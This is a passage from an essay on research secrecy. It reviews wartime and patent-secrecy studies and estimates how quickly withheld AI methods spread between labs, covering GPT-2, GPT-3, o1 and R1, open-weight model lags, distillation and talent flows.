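### Scientists cut off after 1914

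*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018), a study of the First World War, comes closer to measuring what happens to rivals. After 1914, Allied scientists and those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers lost much of their access to each other's work. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. The study uses arrival stamps in Harvard's library to measure how long foreign journals were delayed. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s.

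The team then studied more than 35,000 papers published between 1905 and 1930. The share of citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share to research from the author's own country, a drop of about 85 percent from the prewar level. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall disproportionately. This suggests that scientists did not know about the new work, since those who refused to cite an enemy on principle would have dropped the older papers too.

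To find out whether this slowed research, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on enemy science with fields that hadn't. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to the most important research were to work from the enemy camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than the biologists' record would predict. Italian physicists relied on enemy research even more, and their estimated loss relative to a field that used only domestic research was 55 percent. Fields that had relied on enemy science also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination, and their output had not caught up by 1930.

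The war disrupted science in other ways, so the team checked alternative explanations. The results held when they allowed for different trends in each camp and field, and when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research did not die at an unusual rate.

This is the best statistical evidence that losing access to a rival's research slows scientists down, but it concerns a much broader loss than a withheld paper. Scientists lost access to whole journals, conferences and personal contacts for years. The number of large international congresses fell from 443 between 1900 and 1914 to seven between 1915 and 1918. A country that cut off its rivals also lost access to their results.

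Scientists with above-median productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the others, which conflicts with the theory that withholding a result hurts groups of middling ability most. Part of the difference arises because people who publish little have few papers to lose. But losing access to the top 1 percent of research also did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 percent. Strong researchers may be able to rediscover a single withheld result but still be badly hurt by losing a steady supply of the best work.

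### Secrecy orders in peacetime

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied orders under the Invention Secrecy Act, the law the Patent Office used against George Davida's encryption device in 1978. They found 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been secret for a time. They wanted to compare secrecy with disclosure, whereas Gross had compared long and short periods of secrecy.

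Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the researchers studied the older patents that secret applications had cited. For example, if a secret application from 1990 cited an antenna patent from 1985, they counted how many later inventions cited the 1985 patent while the secrecy order was in force. They compared this with the count for a similar 1985 patent that an open application had cited. The two older patents had to belong to the same technical class and have the same number of citations up to the year of the order, so that both looked equally promising. After this matching, they had 1,313 older patents linked to secret applications and 3,176 linked to open ones.

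While an order was in force, about 40 percent fewer new inventions built on the older patent. Orders lasted about four years on average. The shortfall continued after the order ended, and they, like Gross, describe it as a lost generation of inventions. A measure based on the similarity of patents' wording gave consistent results.

Their estimated 40 percent decline may partly reflect military interest itself. Officials chose these inventions because they were sensitive, and sensitive research can move into classified programs even without a secrecy order. The team found a similar decline among companies outside the defense industry, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The method also provides no evidence about older patents that nobody built on.

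### Publishing patents sooner

If secrecy slows later invention, earlier disclosure should speed it up. A 1999 law made it possible to test this. Before the law, the US Patent Office published an application only when it granted the patent, on average about three and a half years after filing. The new rule generally required publication after 18 months. In a summary of their study for CEPR, a network of economists, Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu say they compared US patents with European patents on the same inventions, which had always been published after 18 months.

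Publishing about two years earlier raised citations to the US patents by nearly 15 percent over ten years, relative to their European twins. The first citation came 25 percent sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that inventors duplicated less work. The large companies most affected by the rule increased their research spending. In the debate over the law, 26 Nobel laureates had warned that early disclosure would reduce invention.

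Hegde and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because the European version had already made each invention public. But the figure could also be too high, since once both versions were available at the same time, an inventor or examiner who would have cited the European patent might have cited the American one instead.

Two other studies support the same conclusion, according to de Rassenfosse and colleagues. Local patenting rose after the US Patent Office opened regional patent libraries between 1975 and 1997, and invention increased after British law began to require disclosure in 1734.

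### What carries over to AI

The patent studies and the study of interrupted science both found that fewer researchers build on a result when they cannot see it. That probably holds for AI methods too, but whether it is a loss depends on the method. Fewer improvements would be a loss for a medical diagnosis program, but preventing improvements would be the purpose of keeping a tool for attacking hospitals secret. None of the studies separates useful later work from harmful later work.

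The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over to AI labs. A wartime inventor who applied for a patent had intended to disclose the invention, but AI companies usually protect training methods as trade secrets and never file an application, so researchers have no list of hidden methods to sample from. Patent secrecy also lasted for years, while Google DeepMind's reported embargo on certain papers lasts six months, in a field where methods go out of date faster. By 1943, patent applications had fallen by nearly half as people and money moved into war production. Today several well-funded AI companies are working on the same problems, so rivals have a better chance of finding a hidden method on their own.

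Gross's finding about firms leaving a field has little bearing on voluntary secrecy. An AI company that hides its training method can still sell the model, whereas the wartime orders delayed the patent and sometimes, it seems, the product. The finding is more relevant to compulsory rules, such as those the NSA was reportedly considering for AI cryptography research in 2026. If such rules had similar effects, small companies without government contracts would be the most likely to give up the work. Large companies might benefit, because their smaller rivals would learn less.

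The contractors' results offer some support for sharing sensitive findings within a trusted group, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Firms that could show secret inventions to approved partners had no detectable loss of citations. However, the contractors were mostly large firms with government money, and either their size or their funding could explain the result.

For AI policy, the most important missing measurement is secrecy's effect on adversaries. The later inventors in the patent studies had filed for US patents, and most of the people from whom the wartime orders withheld information were on the American side. To measure the effect on the enemy, a researcher could match the secret American applications with German and Japanese patents and laboratory reports from the same years, and check whether the enemy reached the secret inventions later than the ones the Americans had left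 open.

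## How fast withheld AI methods spread

Nobody has measured how long the wartime secrecy orders delayed Germany or Japan. AI companies are easier to observe because they release models that anyone can test, so researchers can tell when one company's model caught up with another's. It is harder to learn when the leading company first had the method, or how the other got it.

### Rebuilding GPT-2 in 2019

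In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 and released a version 8 percent as large, according to MIT Technology Review. Outsiders who wanted a full-size copy had to train their own model with 1.5 billion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student and later Conjecture's chief executive, trained his own version of OpenAI's GPT-2 by himself. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes about a week of training on Google's specialized chips, after he struggled with their documentation. His model was weaker than OpenAI's, and he decided not to release it after other people argued with him about the risks. He explained in *Addendum* that even a weak model might help someone create a better one.

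In August the two Brown University students released a full-size model, as Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*. This was six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI published its own full-size model. The students pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to rebuild.

OpenAI was probably the only holder of the full model for less than six months, because others rebuilt it before anyone released a copy publicly. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size version. When OpenAI finished its staged release in November, it acknowledged that others had been publishing larger models since August.

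### Cottier's study of GPT-3

GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper on it in May 2020 but withheld the weights and training code, and sold access online. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models.

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. In May 2022, Meta became the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3 and share an equally good model, OPT-175B. Cottier puts the gap between GPT-3 and OPT-175B at 23 months, so researchers outside the large laboratories waited more than three times as long for such a model as DeepMind took to build one. EleutherAI, a research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3. After more than a year, using donated computing, it had a model with 20 billion parameters,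 compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

Secrecy explains little of this delay, since most of the ideas were public. Cottier thinks the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people able to train such large models. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and that Meta's, two years later, cost only $1.7 million, partly because chips had improved.

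He also tried to estimate what secrecy itself did. He thinks OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months longer than it needed to, and DeepMind the Gopher paper for about nine. Both seem to have acted partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier believes that these delays slowed other groups significantly, but he gave no figure. For other effects he gave a best guess and a range that he thought had a 90 percent chance of containing the true value:

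| Effect | Best guess | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| How long another group would have needed to discover GPT-3's abilities, or the scaling laws behind them, if nobody had published the papers | 6 months | 1–18 months |
| How much knowing that GPT-3 existed sped up work at DeepMind and Google | 6 months | 1–18 months |
| How much time public training code would have saved EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
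| How much time public training code would have saved Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |

The difference between EleutherAI and Meta fits Shevlane and Dafoe's theory that code mainly helps weaker groups, since Meta's engineers could write most of it themselves. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but Cottier thinks they had not been convinced until GPT-3 that making language models larger would improve them so predictably. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that the company had begun to scale up its models before GPT-3, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

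These figures are one analyst's judgments. Cottier drew on papers, training logs and conversations, but nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret. His ranges describe his own uncertainty, not variation in a statistical sample. A range of one to 18 months covers both the possibility that publishing made almost no difference and the possibility that it lost OpenAI a long lead. He also could not tell whether DeepMind and Google had reacted to the paper, to inside knowledge or to the excitement after the public tried GPT-3.

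### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the training method. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, along with its weights.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran both companies' models through the same tests. R1 began about 12 points behind, and a revised R1 closed the gap in May 2025, a delay of 8.5 months. The four-month figure is closer to the time a rival took to acquire the method, while 8.5 months is the time it took to match the result.

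OpenAI's real head start was longer still. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Buck and Anders trace the work to a project called Q* that existed by November 2023, ten months before the release. DeepSeek's model came at least 14 months after that project began. No rival released a comparable model during the ten months of secrecy, but several did within months of the announcement, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress.

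Announcing that a method is possible seems to speed its spread considerably, but public release dates can be a misleading measure of how fast it spreads. A footnote in the Epoch AI article relays a secondhand report that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five months after o1-preview. If the report is right, the release dates overstate the delay about tenfold in this case.

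DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in late 2020 but disclosed only its broad design. A small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The academics worked without the missing details, since the two teams published on the same day in July 2021. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Secrecy was only part of the reason for this gap, since Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much computing power as DeepMind.

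### Lags in 2025 and 2026

Most recent measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Since the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, people often use this comparison interchangeably with one between Chinese and American models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its own estimates. Epoch measures general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Epoch has also tested hacking skills and reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, published its first estimate for hacking skills in July 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported it. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, eight of them with questions that developers could not see in advance. A news analysis by Ahmed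 (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, considers Chinese companies in particular.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
| 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
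| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Open-weight and closed models, tasks for AI agents | 4.8 and 6 months, for two closed models |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
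| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months |

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. Open-weight models look closer to the leaders on public tests, probably because developers can train them on similar questions. The Chinese company Moonshot reported in July 2026 that its open-weight model Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests, but Moonshot chose which results to publish.

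The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. In May 2026 Epoch AI described the same gap as four months or 8 points on its index. But it has also calculated that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap can be much longer if the leader has just made a large advance.

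The gap between American and Chinese models does seem to have grown in late 2026. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (8 December 2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 18 points on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, up from 4 in January. Part of the increase reflects changes Artificial Analysis made to its tests during the year, which gave more weight to private questions and complex tasks. But the article also reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the American leader gained 7 points and the Chinese leader 1.

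The 90-day lag that an anonymous source gave Reuters, in a story Geo News carried on 7 December 2026, looks too short. It matches Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for open-weight models, but nearly every later measurement is longer. A two-month pause in cryptography research would use up two thirds of the American lead if the lag is three months, but less than a third if it is seven. Nobody has published a measurement for code-breaking itself, and the estimates for hacking, a related skill, are closer to six months.

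### How the methods get out

A rival can learn a withheld method from staff who change employers, from hints in the developer's publications, or by theft. It can also discover the method independently, or copy a finished model's abilities without learning how the developer trained it. Nobody has measured how much each route contributes, and a company that copied a method has good reason not to reveal how it did so.

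Economists know more about staff changing jobs than about other ways methods spread between firms. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) finds that when AI specialists change firms, the productivity gains that spread are two to three times larger than for other IT workers. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier research in which firms gained technical know-how by recruiting engineers from knowledgeable employers. New employees also bring tacit knowledge. However, these studies measure gains across many ordinary firms and don't follow any particular secret training method from one AI laboratory to another.

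Anthropic is the clearest case of people taking their knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded it, including some who had built GPT-3. One outsider guesses that it matched GPT-3 internally in mid-2021, about six months after its founding, without announcing it. Staff moves probably help Chinese companies less. Epoch AI observes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for price differences.

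People also talk without changing jobs. Buck and Anders report that friends at one AI company often pass on good gossip about another. They guess that working inside a leading company gives a researcher about as much useful information as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the employees they asked gave a similar median figure. Their estimate is for information that matters for AI safety and compares employees with a well-connected outsider, so it may not apply to a competitor trying to copy a training method.

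The evidence with the clearest dates is about published hints, as with o1 and AlphaFold 2. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that accelerated later models, ahead of donated computing and open-source software. Such publicity is a hint that a company can't easily avoid giving if it wants to sell the product.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, which is often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly made at least 10 million exchanges, which might amount to 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Epoch AI notes that 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. On a mathematics competition test, R1 scored 79.8 percent, the largest of these models scored 72.6 percent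 and the smallest scored 28.9 percent.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach similar ability with several times less computing, and considers it the best explanation of how poorer laboratories keep up. This is the closest thing to an estimate of how much any one channel contributes to the spread of methods. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three American rivals began sharing information to detect such copying.

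Distillation also makes secrecy harder to measure, because a developer can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, without learning how the model was trained. A Chinese model might match an American one within six months even though its developer never learned the American method. Buck and Anders therefore think the gap in ability understates how far open developers trail in algorithms.

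The evidence on theft is the weakest. A former Google engineer's conviction for taking AI trade secrets shows that theft happens, but not that any rival built a better model as a result. Cottier left espionage and staff leaks out of his 2022 study because they did not seem to have mattered by then. A successful thief would try to leave no evidence, so the lack of known cases where theft helped a rival is only weak evidence that there were none.

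Independent discovery happens, though Cottier thought it played no significant part in the spread of models like GPT-3. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them. If DeepMind had kept the laws secret, it would therefore have held back universities and smaller companies, but not its two main rivals. However, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies may not have discovered the laws independently of each other.

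### What a lag measures

A company that learned every hidden method on the day a rival released a model would still trail that rival, because it would have to train a new model while the rival kept improving. Epoch AI supposes that this training might take three months, so secrecy may account for very little of a four-month lag.

Computing power accounts for much of the rest of the gap between American and Chinese models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so the gap would exist even if every laboratory published its methods. Ahmed blames the growing gap on those controls and a crackdown on distillation.

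In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these causes. They used the training compute, release period and developer of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to predict each model's score on a broad knowledge test. If a company's models consistently score higher than their compute and release period predict, the method attributes the difference to the company.

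These company effects explained 14 to 18 percent of the differences in performance. Among the best models, computing power explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences. Shared progress in algorithms was equivalent to multiplying everyone's computing power by 7.5 over the period, but the computing power used for the top model grew roughly 5,000-fold. Proprietary techniques mattered more for small, efficient models.

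This is the best available evidence that secret methods play a limited part at the frontier, but the company effect includes advantages besides secrecy, such as better data, better engineers and the help of a company's own larger models. Microsoft had the largest estimated advantage, about 60 times the efficiency of small developers, although it has released the weights of its small Phi models and described how it trained them. The method also misses some secrets. If a company invents something halfway through the period, much of the benefit falls into the 32 to 47 percent of variation that the model leaves unexplained. The data end in March 2025, when rivals were only beginning to copy o1.

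To isolate the effect of secrecy, a researcher would need to know when the first company had each method, when that company published or announced it, and when each rival first used it in training. The researcher would then compare withheld methods with similar ones that companies published immediately. Comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with one another would largely remove the effect of chip controls, since all three have enormous computing resources. Using training records instead of test scores would remove the effect of distillation.

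Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo could provide the comparison. Its researchers could immediately publish papers they finished shortly before the rule took effect, but had to hold similar papers they finished shortly afterwards. If secrecy works, rivals should have adopted the later methods more slowly. This comparison has the same advantage as Gross's use of the 1945 mass release. It would require Google's internal dates and its rivals' training logs, which companies have no commercial reason to share. An outside evaluator such as METR, which has already worked with Anthropic's internal data, might be able to collect them in confidence.

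The o1 case needs fewer records. Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek could each check their plans and experiments from November 2023 to September 2024, when OpenAI was keeping the method to itself. These would show whether each lab was already close to the method or started on it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked.
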